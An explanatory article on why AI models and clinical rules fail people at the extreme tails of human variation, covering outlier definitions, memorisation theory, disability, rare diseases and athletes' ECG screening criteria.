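# How AI models fail people at the extreme tails of human variation

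## What it means to be at the extreme tail of human variation

On most traits, such as height, heart rhythm, age and memory, the majority of people are fairly close together and a few are far from the rest, in what statisticians call the tails of a distribution. An Olympic rower, a woman of 108 and a child whose disease affects forty known families are all in a tail of some kind. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read heart traces, screen job applicants and answer medical questions using patterns drawn from data about large numbers of people. Someone in a tail resembles few of those people, so a system can perform well on average and badly for that person.

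### How developers fit and score a model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, from a handful to billions. To fit one, developers collect examples with known answers, such as heart traces from patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. A computer then adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs are close to the known answers on average across all the examples. The training distribution is the range of cases the model learned from and how often each kind occurred. Chatbots start out in much the same way, with text as the data and the next word as the answer. To test a fitted model, developers run it on a test set, made up of examples they kept out of the fitting, and count its mistakes. The test set is often a random slice of the same collection, so people who are rare in the training data are also rare in the test set.

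Suppose a test set holds 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a heart condition. The model flags 90 of those 100, and it also flags 45 of the 900 healthy people. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly clears, is 855 out of 900, or 95%. Both figures depend on the cut-off score above which the model flags someone. Lowering it catches more sick people but also flags more healthy ones. A third measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), does not depend on a single cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

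Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 people a 20% risk of a condition and 20 of them turn out to have it, the model is well calibrated at that level. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) ranks calibration among the most important measures, because wrong risk figures lead doctors to treat too many people or too few.

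All of these figures are averages over the test set. If ten of the thousand people share a rare trait, a model that is wrong about all ten and right about everyone else is 99% accurate. Good calibration can hide similar errors. Of the 100 people with a stated risk of 20%, the condition might affect 8 of the 10 who have the rare trait and 12 of the other 90. The total of 20 matches the stated risk, even though the risk for people with the trait is 80%. A tail subgroup is a set of people, like these ten, who share a rare trait and make up a very small fraction of the data. The obvious remedy is to score the model on them separately, but with ten people, a single patient changes the result by ten percentage points.

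### Defining an outlier

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), a survey of methods for finding unusual data, gives the usual mathematical definition. Suppose x is all of a person's recorded values taken together, and p(x) is the probability density at x, or roughly how closely other cases cluster around that point. The unusual cases are all the x for which p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a low threshold. The threshold is chosen to suit the purpose, so a hospital worried about missing a case will set it differently from a factory worried about false alarms.

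Some researchers classify these low-density cases by origin. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) illustrates the categories with a population of horses. A zebra is an anomaly because a different process produced it, a small Falabella horse is an outlier because it is a rare example from the same population, and a new breed of horse is a novelty because the population itself has changed. A person in the tail is an outlier in this sense, a rare but full member of the population.

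Whether a person is an outlier to an AI model depends on the model's training data. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), a Canadian guide for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, describes an outlier as someone whose data lies outside, or at the edge of, the examples a model learned from. Similarly, an outlier here means a person whose traits, singly or in combination, are far from those of most people in the training data. Someone can be rare in the data without being rare in the world. Children, for example, are outliers to a model that developers fitted only to adults, and the developers can fix that by collecting data on children. A person with a one-in-a-million condition is rare in both, and even a perfectly fair sample of 100,000 people would probably contain nobody like them.

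Whether a value is extreme also depends on context. A height of 120 cm is unremarkable among people of all ages but extreme for a forty-year-old. The relevant density here is p(x | t), the density of the value x given some further fact t, in this case the person's age.

### One rare trait or a rare combination

Medical laboratories mostly judge one trait at a time. They compare each result with a reference interval, usually the middle 95% of results from healthy people, so one healthy person in twenty falls outside it on any given test. Timbrell (2024) explains in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* that if tests are independent and each has a chance p of a result outside the interval, the chance that all n results fall inside is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.05, that chance is 90% for two tests, 60% for ten and about 36% for twenty, so nearly two healthy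 people in three would be unusual on at least one of twenty traits. Timbrell cautions that real test results tend to be correlated, which usually raises the share of people with every result inside the interval, but having at least one unusual trait is still common.

It is also possible to be unusual with no unusual trait at all. Take two traits that normally rise and fall together, with a correlation r of 0.8, and measure each in standard deviations from its mean (a standard deviation being the typical spread of a trait around its average). Call the two values a and b. The Mahalanobis distance measures how odd the pair is, allowing for the correlation:

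D² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², measures how unusual a person's combination of traits is, given how the traits are correlated. For two traits that follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, 95% of people have a D² below 5.991. If the correlation between the traits is 0.8, someone 2.1 standard deviations above the mean on both is outside both 95% reference intervals but has a D² of only 4.9, because people who are high on one trait are usually high on the other. Someone 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on one trait and 1.5 below on the other is within both intervals but has a D² of 22.5, because that combination is rare.

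Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated two blood measures of iron. When the correlation between the measures was 0.8, about 32% of the simulated people with an unusual combination of results had both results inside the normal intervals. A check that looks at each trait separately will miss such people. The data were synthetic and bell-shaped, so the figure illustrates how this can happen but doesn't estimate how often clinics see such patients.

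### The Air Force's search for an average man

The best-known demonstration of how traits combine concerns the middle of the distribution. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used body measurements from a 1950 survey of 4,063 men who flew for the United States Air Force. Daniels chose ten measurements useful in designing clothing, and said that measurements for cockpits or seats would have given much the same result. A man counted as "approximately average" on a measurement if he was within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, with the limits rounded to the nearest whole centimetre. On most measurements, about 25 to 30% of the men qualified. Daniels then took the measurements in order, dropping the men who fell outside the limits on each one.

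The last column below shows how many men would have remained if the ten measurements were independent, calculated by multiplying the shares of men who were near average on each one.

| Measurement | Men near average on this one | Men left at this step | Men expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
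| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

None of the 4,063 men was near average on all ten measurements. A rough calculation gives nearly the same result. If 30% of men pass each measurement independently, about 0.02 men (0.3^10 × 4,063) should pass all ten. Two men remained after nine measurements, far more than the 0.05 expected under independence, because a man with an average chest is more likely than others to have an average waist. But the correlation was far too weak for anyone to pass all ten. Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the last two men. Only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population, while 29 were below that range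 and 9 were above it.

Seventy years later, Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, using a slightly wider band of 0.35 standard deviations. Only three of 6,068 American soldiers (0.05%) fell within the band on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians did. The claim that no average person exists is therefore not quite literally true. All three soldiers were men. The study calculated its averages from men and women together, and no woman remained after the sixth measurement.

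Daniels showed that almost nobody is typical in every respect, but this doesn't make everyone an outlier. A man who misses the average band by a centimetre on two measurements is still close to thousands of others, and a model has plenty of data about people like him to draw on. For a particular person, the useful questions are how far they are from average and on which traits.

### What an outlier is not

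An age of 113 in a hospital file could be a typing error or a true age. Checking such an extreme value takes evidence from outside the file, such as a repeat measurement or a birth certificate. Analysts often assume that these values are errors and delete the records before they fit a model. Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, warn that this routine cleaning removes real people along with the errors. It also makes people like them rarer in the remaining data.

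Belonging to a large disadvantaged group is different from being at the extreme tail. OCAD University gives the example of a hiring tool whose developers used past records in which few women held senior posts. The tool may come to associate seniority with men because the records reflect past discrimination, even though women are half of humanity and the records contain plenty of them. The two problems overlap, since poverty or an interrupted career can make a person's data unusual and expose them to prejudice.

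A model can also fail ordinary people when the conditions of its use change. If a hospital buys a scanner from another manufacturer, a model that worked well can start to fail on patients of every kind, even though the patients have not changed. Refitting the model to the new scanner can help all of them at once, but a patient with a one-in-a-million anatomy remains an outlier on either machine.

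### Two hard cases

A person can be rare in a way that has no bearing on the task. As Trewin and colleagues write, "What defines an outlier depends on the application." They point out that a badly built online testing site may shut out people who can work only with a keyboard, but does not disadvantage wheelchair users. A person of very short stature is an outlier to a medical model that uses height, but not to a model that transcribes speech.

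A rare trait matters if it changes either the right answer or the data that reaches the model, so it is harder than it looks to show that a trait is irrelevant. Facial movement has nothing to do with skill at bookkeeping, for example, but some hiring systems score video interviews, and an applicant with facial paralysis will produce video unlike most other applicants'.

Someone who is rare only in a trait nobody records poses a harder problem. Trewin and colleagues describe a person who takes a test slowly because typing is hard for them, or because their assistive software struggles with the page. The system records the time but not the reason. In the recorded data, this person looks the same as the many people who are slow because they do not know the material, so p(x) is high and the formal definition classes them as ordinary. No method that examines only the recorded data can pick them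 out. The definition in terms of a person's traits includes unrecorded ones, so it correctly classes this person as rare, but nobody can calculate it. Low density in the recorded data is a useful warning sign, but a model may still be a poor fit for someone whose data has high density.

### Disability and the limits of categories

Jutta Treviranus, who founded and directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, argues that people with disabilities are far more varied than any category suggests. Since 1979 she has asked people what they need to thrive and plotted their answers. In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, she calls the result a "human starburst", with 80% of the points clustered in the central 20% of the space and the other 20% scattered further and further apart across the rest. Disabled people's needs lie mostly in the scattered region.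 In a 2026 episode of the podcast This is HCD, *Dr. Jutta Treviranus*, she said that "the only common data characteristic in disability is distance from the average". Even among blind people, the needs of someone blind from birth differ greatly from those of someone who lost their sight later. In *The AI Magnifying Mirror*, she writes that people with disabilities are generally "an N of 1", a sample with one member.

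If that is right, balancing data to match the population will not be enough, because a group that makes up a millionth of the population will still make up only a millionth of the data. *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Accessibility Standards Canada, 2025), a national standard from a committee that Treviranus chaired, uses the term "statistical discrimination" for the harm that statistical reasoning does to outliers. It holds that proportional representation in data cannot cure this harm.

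Treviranus gives the example of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards through intersections. Treviranus tested a recording of her friend on several models meant to guide automated vehicles, and every model chose to drive on. The developers then added data on wheelchair users, but on the retest the models chose to drive on with greater confidence, because people in wheelchairs nearly always move forwards. Treviranus dates the test to 2015 in her talk *We Count* and to 2013 in the podcast, and she does not name the models or give figures in either. The story shows how a category such as "wheelchair user" can conceal a person who differs from most others in it, but a single anecdote does not show how often this happens.

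Trewin and colleagues argue that a fairness test that treats disabled people as a single group will miss biases against people with particular kinds of disability. Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, writes in *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that these subgroups are small and their members still vary greatly, so representative data may be practically impossible to get for some subgroups.

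The starburst is weaker evidence. Treviranus calls the collection informal and describes no method for turning open answers into positions on a plot, so the 80 and the 20 are better read as illustrations than as measurements. The Canadian standard also goes too far when it adds that statistical reasoning is inaccurate or wrong for people who are not statistically average, which by Daniels's count would be practically everyone. The claim about variety is better supported, though how much variety matters depends on the task. People who stutter have little else in common, but their speech may be similar enough for a specialised speech-recognition model to serve them. Trewin and colleagues discuss this option, with warnings about privacy and consent. The woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards may not belong to any tail subgroup whose members are similar enough for a specialised model to serve.

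## Why a model goes wrong on a rare person

A model can fail someone in the tail for four reasons. Its training data may have contained too few similar people. A reading that means one thing in most people may mean something else in this person. The model may never have received the fact that sets the person apart. And the developers may have altered or deleted records like this person's before training. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies, and more data helps with only some of them.

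### A worked example

Suppose a model has to predict how many units of a drug each patient needs. For 99% of patients the answer is 0, and for the 1% who carry a certain gene variant it is 10. If nothing in the records distinguishes the carriers, the model has to give everyone the same number, c. Developers often score such predictions by their average squared error, which here is

0.99c² + 0.01(10 − c)²

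This is smallest when c is 0.1, the average need. That prediction is off by 0.1 for most patients but by 9.9 for the carriers. The average error across all patients is about 0.2 units, so the model looks very accurate.

If the records include a genetic test, a model flexible enough to treat carriers separately can predict 0 for one group and 10 for the other. Without the test result, a larger model does no better than a small one, because the carriers' records look like everyone else's. A symptom that is more common in carriers helps, but less than the test. If every carrier has the symptom, but so do 1% of the other patients, about half the people with it are carriers. The best prediction for everyone with the symptom is about 5, which is wrong for all of them.

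Even when the model has the test result, it needs carriers in its training data. If one person in 100 carries the variant, a random training set of 100 patients has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no carriers. A set of 100,000 has the same chance of missing a variant that one person in 100,000 carries. A single carrier may not be enough. If carriers' needs average 10 units with a standard deviation of 3, an estimate of that average from one carrier is typically off by about 3 units, and an estimate from 100 carriers by about 0.3.

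Data preparation can undo all of this. Analysts often treat values more than three standard deviations from the mean as probable errors. Here the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1, so the rule flags every value above roughly 3.1, including every carrier's. Deleting those records leaves no carriers in the training data. Clipping the values, which means replacing each with the nearest allowed one, trains the model to predict that carriers need about 3.1 units. If analysts also delete the extreme records from the test set, nobody who needs the drug is left in it, and the model gets a perfect score.

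No statistical rule can reliably separate errors from accurate data about rare people. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation in machine learning, points out that a mislabelled record and a useful example of a rare group are statistically indistinguishable during training. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022) suggests that better data on disabled people may also require more inclusive ways of deciding which data are outliers.

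### When the same signal means something else

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, can look like a heart attack. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) describes how it can cause chest pain, changes in the heart trace and a marked rise in troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. In most patients these signs suggest a blocked artery, but in a patient with myocarditis the arteries are open. A model fitted mainly to heart attacks has a rule that works for most people with these signs but fails for the patient with myocarditis.

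More examples of myocarditis will help only if something in the data distinguishes the two conditions. Doctors may need a magnetic resonance scan or a biopsy to make the diagnosis. If the model receives only the heart trace and the blood test, it lacks the deciding information and will keep giving the more common answer.

Treviranus's friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards may be another case of a misleading signal. A wheelchair usually faces the way its user is going, but hers faces the opposite way. Training on footage of ordinary wheelchair users would then strengthen the wrong rule, which would fit the models' greater confidence on the retest.

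The story has spread beyond its source. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) quotes it from Treviranus's October 2018 blog post, *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better*. In the post, her explanation about ordinary wheelchair users is a guess, which she introduces with "I can only presume". Trewin and colleagues, in a paper Treviranus co-wrote, mention a participant at a workshop that same month who described a friend who moves this way, but they don't mention any test of a model. Moura retells the story with a test and labels it anecdotal evidence.

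That caution is missing from *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026), which cites the report by Whittaker and colleagues for the claim that studies have shown self-driving systems often struggle to recognise wheelchair users. On that point, the report offers Treviranus's story and an argument that such failures are likely, but no measured error rate. The 2026 paper's own experiment tracked the eye movements of 1,272 people and did not test any vehicles.

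In 2018, a self-driving Uber in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Whittaker and colleagues cite a federal investigation, which found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle". The investigators also found that the system did not recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks. People and bicycles are both common on roads, but the system handled this combination badly.

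Video shows both which way a person is moving and which way their wheelchair faces, so a flexible model could learn to rely on the movement if its training data included enough people who travel backwards. More footage of people who travel forwards would not teach it that. Whittaker and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from Treviranus's story that no amount of additional data can solve the problem.

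### The average patient fallacy

Azhir, Murphy and Estiri of Massachusetts General Hospital argue that medical models fail rare patients because of the goal developers set for them. They open with a healthy 23-year-old woman whose lungs failed in a very rare reaction to Bactrim, an antibiotic she was taking for acne. The hospital's early-warning system never raised an alert. Its developers had fitted it largely to lung failure caused by sepsis, pneumonia and trauma. It relied on signs such as positive bacterial cultures, but her cultures were sterile.

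Their argument begins with the mathematics of training. Developers choose a model's adjustable numbers, written θ, to minimise the expected loss:

θ* = arg min E[L(y, f_θ(x))]

Here x is a patient's data, y is the true outcome, f_θ(x) is the model's prediction and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The expectation E weights each kind of patient by how often it occurs. The paper then assumes that patients are either a common type, with share 1 − π, or a rare type, with share π, where π is far below 1%.

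The paper uses this to derive a limit on the rare patients' influence. During training, a computer adjusts θ in small steps, using the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each number in θ changes. According to the paper, the rare patients' contribution to the gradient is at most π/(1 − π) times that of the common patients. If one patient in a thousand is rare, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. The paper adds that as π approaches zero, the trained model approaches one trained on common patients alone. It calls the result a "majority-phenotype machine" (a phenotype is a set of observable characteristics).

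The paper's ethical premise is that how often a condition occurs is a poor guide to how much it matters, because a patient with a rare condition may have more to lose from a missed diagnosis and doctors may learn more from the case. The paper concludes that minimising average loss conflicts with medicine's duty to each patient. It proposes measuring the gap between rare and common cases and giving important rare cases more weight in training.

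### Whether low prevalence drowns out rare cases

The premise about expected loss is correct, but the limit on the gradient holds only if a typical rare patient produces a gradient no larger than a typical common patient's. A patient whom the model gets badly wrong usually produces a much larger gradient.

In the drug example, with squared error, the gradient from one patient is 2(c − y). When the model predicts 0.1 for everyone, each common patient contributes 0.2 and each carrier contributes −19.8. Multiplying these by each group's share of the population gives 0.198 and −0.198. The paper's formula would limit the carriers to about 1% of the common patients' influence, but the two groups' influences are equal in size and opposite in direction. This holds wherever the total gradient is zero, because the two contributions must cancel.

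Whether the claim holds for the finished model depends on what information the model has. Without a genetic test, the best single prediction is 10π, which shrinks to zero as carriers become rarer. With the test, a flexible model can use a separate number for carriers, and only carriers affect that number. Its best value is 10 whether carriers make up 1% of patients or one in a million, but the training data must contain enough carriers for the model to learn it, whatever their share. A hospital network with ten million records has about ten people with a one-in-a-million condition, while a single hospital with 50,000 records probably has none.

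Low prevalence does slow learning, however. Suppose the predictions for carriers and for everyone else both start at 5, and each training step changes each prediction by a tenth of its gradient. The prediction for everyone else comes within 0.05 of the right answer after 21 steps, while the prediction for carriers takes about 2,300. Developers who stop training once the average score levels off may stop before the model has fitted the rare group.

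Real models also fit many unusual training cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that standard methods for training large neural networks typically reach 95–100% accuracy on the training data, including outliers and mislabelled examples. A model that ignored rare cases could not reach that accuracy. But high training accuracy does not show that a model serves rare patients well, because it can fit one rare patient's record and still be wrong about the next patient of the same kind.

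The cancer example in *The Average Patient Fallacy* is explained much better by a missing test result than by the size of the group. Azhir and colleagues write that mutations in the EGFR gene occur in 10–15% of non-small-cell lung cancers in Western populations. That share is far larger than the paper's mathematics assumes. With drugs that target the mutation, close to 70% of these patients respond, compared with 10% of unselected patients. If one patient in eight has the mutation, this group accounts for nearly nine-tenths of all responses. A model given the mutation test result could easily learn this pattern, but without it the model has to spread the responses across all patients.

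The paper reports no experiments, and its account of the Bactrim case does not show that frequency weighting caused the missed alert. A system that looks for positive cultures would probably miss a patient with sterile cultures no matter how its developers had weighted the cases.

A perfectly calibrated model may correctly give a patient with chest pain only a 1% chance of having a rare and deadly form of myocarditis. Whether that chance justifies a scan depends on how much harm a missed case would do, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

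### Why accuracy can depend on memorising rare cases

A model memorises an example if it gets the example right only because that example was in its training data. Feldman gave a mathematical argument that a model may need to memorise rare examples to predict new cases well. Machine learning students often learn to treat memorisation as the opposite of learning, because a model that memorises its data may do badly on new cases.

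The theory treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. A few are common, and a long tail of others are rare. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. A single example might come from a group with a frequency of around 1/n, which is common enough that new members will probably turn up later, or from a group so rare that no other member ever will. One example is not enough to tell which. A model that doesn't memorise such examples avoids storing the useless ones but also loses the useful ones.

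Feldman's main result puts a price on this:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

The quantity τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the data. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible subpopulations, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. Each of these that the model fails to fit adds about τ₁ to its error. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples, which is roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. A model that fits none of them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable rate of around 15%.

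The theory also explains why memorising a wrong label can be the best available policy. A model should ignore a wrong label when many similar examples have the correct one, but without such neighbours, the example's own label is the best evidence, even though it will sometimes be wrong. This suggests that, in data cleaning, an odd label among many similar records is a better candidate for correction than an odd label on a record unlike any other.

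The theory is less useful for people in the extreme tail than it first appears, because it concerns overall accuracy, to which very rare groups contribute almost nothing. Memorising the one patient with a disease that affects one person in ten million barely changes a model's average accuracy, though it could make a great difference to the next patient with that disease. Feldman also assumes that a correct prediction for one member of a subpopulation makes correct predictions for the others more likely. This is plausible for a disease that looks much the same in everyone, but less so for the people Treviranus describes as an "N of 1", who may share little beyond a label.

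### Feldman and Zhang's test

To test the theory directly, researchers would have to train a model with and without each example, many times over to average out chance. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, that would take millions of training runs. To reduce the computation, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each model a different random 70% of the training images. An image's memorisation score is the difference in accuracy on that image between the models that trained on it and those that did not. If 90% of the models with the image label it correctly and 20% of those without it do, the score is 0.7.

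About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, but if the memorised images had been useless, removing them would not have lowered accuracy. The researchers found that the high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual but valid pictures and errors, as the theory predicts.

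They then looked for individual training images that helped the models with particular test images. They found 1,641 pairs in which the models had memorised the training image and its presence raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and for 1,298 of them only one training image had an effect that large. In most pairs the two pictures were visibly similar. Removing one unusual photograph from the training set could therefore noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on a similar test image.

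The experiment used photographs of objects, so its results may not hold for medical records. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples of each digit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far the theory's formal settings extend to more typical datasets. It also warns that memorisation can make a model worse when many labels are wrong. This may apply to rare diseases, since a patient's first diagnosis is often mistaken.

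*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. If this holds for medical data, a model that has memorised one patient with a rare heart defect and another with a rare blood disorder might do better on someone who has both. The benefit would be limited when one condition changes how the other shows up.

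### What privacy and compression cost rare people

If accuracy on rare cases depends on memorising them, anything that limits memorisation should reduce accuracy most on those cases. One such limit is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record will barely change what a trained model does. Smaller values of a number, ε, give more privacy. Apart from a small technical allowance, including someone's record can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε. Suppose that, without a patient's record, training has a 10% chance of producing a model that classifies that patient correctly. With ε set to 1, including the record can raise that chance to 27% at most. An ordinary patient loses little from this limit, because the model can learn the right answer from thousands of similar records.

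In 2019, Feldman cited earlier results in which models with differential privacy reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without it. Compression, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, can also reduce its capacity to memorise. Feldman offered the long-tail theory as an explanation for experiments in which privacy and compression reduced accuracy disproportionately for less frequent subgroups. Those experiments tested the models and methods of the late 2010s, so the size of the loss may be different today. The conflict between protecting a single record and learning from it still exists, and it is greatest for someone whose record is the only one of its kind.

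### Rare facts and minority preferences in chatbots

A chatbot has an advantage over a model fitted only to patient records because it can learn about a condition from a written description. It may learn which gene causes a disease from one good article, while the other model would need cases. But the gene's name is an arbitrary fact that the chatbot can't work out from other diseases, so if the name appears in only a few documents, the chatbot has to memorise it. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first work to test Feldman's theory on language tasks, and the 2025 survey includes language research in the evidence for it. The theory covers classification, so applying it to the facts in a chatbot's answers is an extrapolation.

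Preference training can also cause chatbots to fail people. In a common version, developers ask raters to choose between two answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a short answer, and 1% need a long one that spells out every step. If the second model has no information about the rater, the most it can learn is that raters prefer the short answer 99% of the time. A chatbot adjusted to get the highest score will give everyone the short answer. The minority has no effect on that answer, whereas the carriers in the drug example moved the prediction slightly, to 0.1.

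This follows from the arithmetic of the method and does not show how often current chatbots fail people this way. A user can also supply the missing fact by asking for every step, and a chatbot that follows the request will serve that user well. But someone who does not realise their needs are unusual, or cannot easily explain them, will still get the answer that suits the majority.

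## Elite athletes, whose healthy readings can look like disease

Years of hard training change the heart, and some of the changes look like disease on medical tests. A resting pulse of 35 can be a sign of fitness in a rower and a warning sign in a hospital patient. If a model is fitted to patient data, most of its examples are of the second kind. Doctors faced the same problem before AI was used, and they dealt with much of it by rewriting their rules for reading electrocardiograms.

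### How training changes the heart

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In a review of how to read athletes' ECGs, Riess, Alba Schmidt and Niederseer (2025) write that training changes the ECGs of about half of all healthy athletes. Regular training strengthens the nerve signals that slow the heart, so a healthy athlete's resting pulse can be as low as 30 beats a minute. It also enlarges the heart's chambers and muscle, which makes the electrical signal bigger. Endurance sports such as rowing and cycling make the heart move large volumes of blood, while weightlifting makes it work against high pressure, and the two leave different patterns.

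In people who aren't athletes, a big signal or a thick heart wall can point to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease that thickens the heart muscle and can cause sudden death. An ultrasound or magnetic resonance scan can often distinguish the disease from the effects of training, but not always. Riess and colleagues describe a grey zone of men whose heart wall is 13 to 16 mm thick at its thickest point and whose scans show no scarring. Doctors can't diagnose these men from thickness alone, so they look for other clues, such as abnormal rhythms during exercise. *WWE athletes' hearts normal, with minor sex differences in size* (Buzby, 2026) reports on a study of professional wrestlers in which some men's hearts had changed shape in response to resistance training, without disease-like thickening.

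A pulse of 35 beats per minute is rare among adults in general but much less rare among endurance athletes. A model that receives only the pulse trace has to compare it with the general population, while a doctor can ask how much the person trains.

### How doctors refitted their reading rules

In 2005, the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) published a list of ECG findings that should lead to further tests in an athlete. According to Riess and colleagues, the list classed up to half of athletes' traces as abnormal. The ESC revised its criteria in 2010, but they still rested mainly on data from white athletes. Up to 12% of Black athletes have a harmless pattern in which the T wave, the part of the trace that shows the heart muscle recovering after a beat, points downwards in the leads at the front of the chest. In a white adult athlete, the same pattern could indicate heart muscle disease.

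Sheikh, Papadakis and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of electrocardiographic criteria for the detection of cardiac abnormalities*, applied three sets of rules to the electrocardiograms of 1,208 Black athletes, 4,297 white athletes and 103 young athletes known to have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Under the newest set, the "refined criteria", several patterns do not count as abnormal when they occur alone.

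| Rules | Black athletes flagged | White athletes flagged | Athletes with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC | 40.4% | 16.2% | 98.1% |
| Seattle (2013) | 18.4% | 7.1% | 98.1% |
| Refined | 11.5% | 5.3% | 98.1% |

Sheikh and colleagues report that specificity rose from 40.3% under the ESC criteria to 84.2% under the refined criteria in Black athletes, and from 73.8% to 94.1% in white athletes. (Riess and colleagues give 82.4% instead of 84.2% and attribute it to the Seattle criteria.) These specificities are hard to reconcile with the table. Serious heart disease is rare in athletes, so criteria that flag 40.4% of them should have a specificity of about 60%. Whether calculated from the table or the reported specificities, though, the refined criteria removed more than 70% of the false alarms in Black athletes, and they caught just as many of the athletes with hypertrophic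 cardiomyopathy.

The researchers reread the same traces and changed only the rules, so the traces already contained the information needed to clear most of these athletes. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to fit a model to such traces.

A later revision, the International Criteria of 2017, cut the false-positive rate among 5,258 American college athletes from 2.8% under the Seattle criteria to 1.3%, according to *18 highlights from the international criteria for ECG interpretation in athletes* (2020). An update followed in 2025.

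Rules adjusted for one group of athletes can still fail another. *The diagnostic accuracy of contemporary ECG interpretation criteria* covers 506 white competitive athletes over 35, of whom 13 had a condition that can lead to sudden death. The 2017 International Criteria missed two athletes with dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart is enlarged and weak. In both, the heart's main electrical direction was tilted to the left, which counts as harmless under those criteria when it occurs alone. The older Seattle criteria did better overall, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.73. Thirteen cases are too few to establish which criteria are better, but a change that spares young athletes unnecessary tests may leave some older ones undiagnosed.

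"Black athletes" is also a coarse category. *Beyond Racial Categorization in Sports Cardiology*, a review, cites a study of professional soccer players in which 13.0% of Black and 6.4% of white players had abnormal traces. In a study of professional American football players, 85% of Black and 65% of white players did. Different reading rules may explain some of the gap between the two studies, but the review argues that sport, geographic origin and sex all affect the trace, and that sorting athletes by race alone misses these effects.

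### Why most alarms are false

Specificity matters so much here because few athletes have a dangerous condition. Vanegas Müller, Joe-Oshodi and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Optimisation for Sports Cardiology*, put the share with a heart defect that could lead to cardiac arrest at up to one in 300. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

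Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 athletes, of whom 0.3%, or 30, have a dangerous condition. It flags 27 of those 30, along with 5% of the 9,970 healthy athletes, or about 499 people. Only 27 of the 526 athletes flagged, about 5%, have the condition.

Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 5.7%, because it would add only three true alarms. Changes in specificity have a far larger effect. At the 40.3% specificity that Sheikh and colleagues report for the ESC criteria in Black athletes, the test would raise about 220 false alarms for every sick athlete it found. At 84.2%, it would raise 58. With the 1.3% false-positive rate of the International Criteria, it would raise about five, and 17% of alarms would be real.

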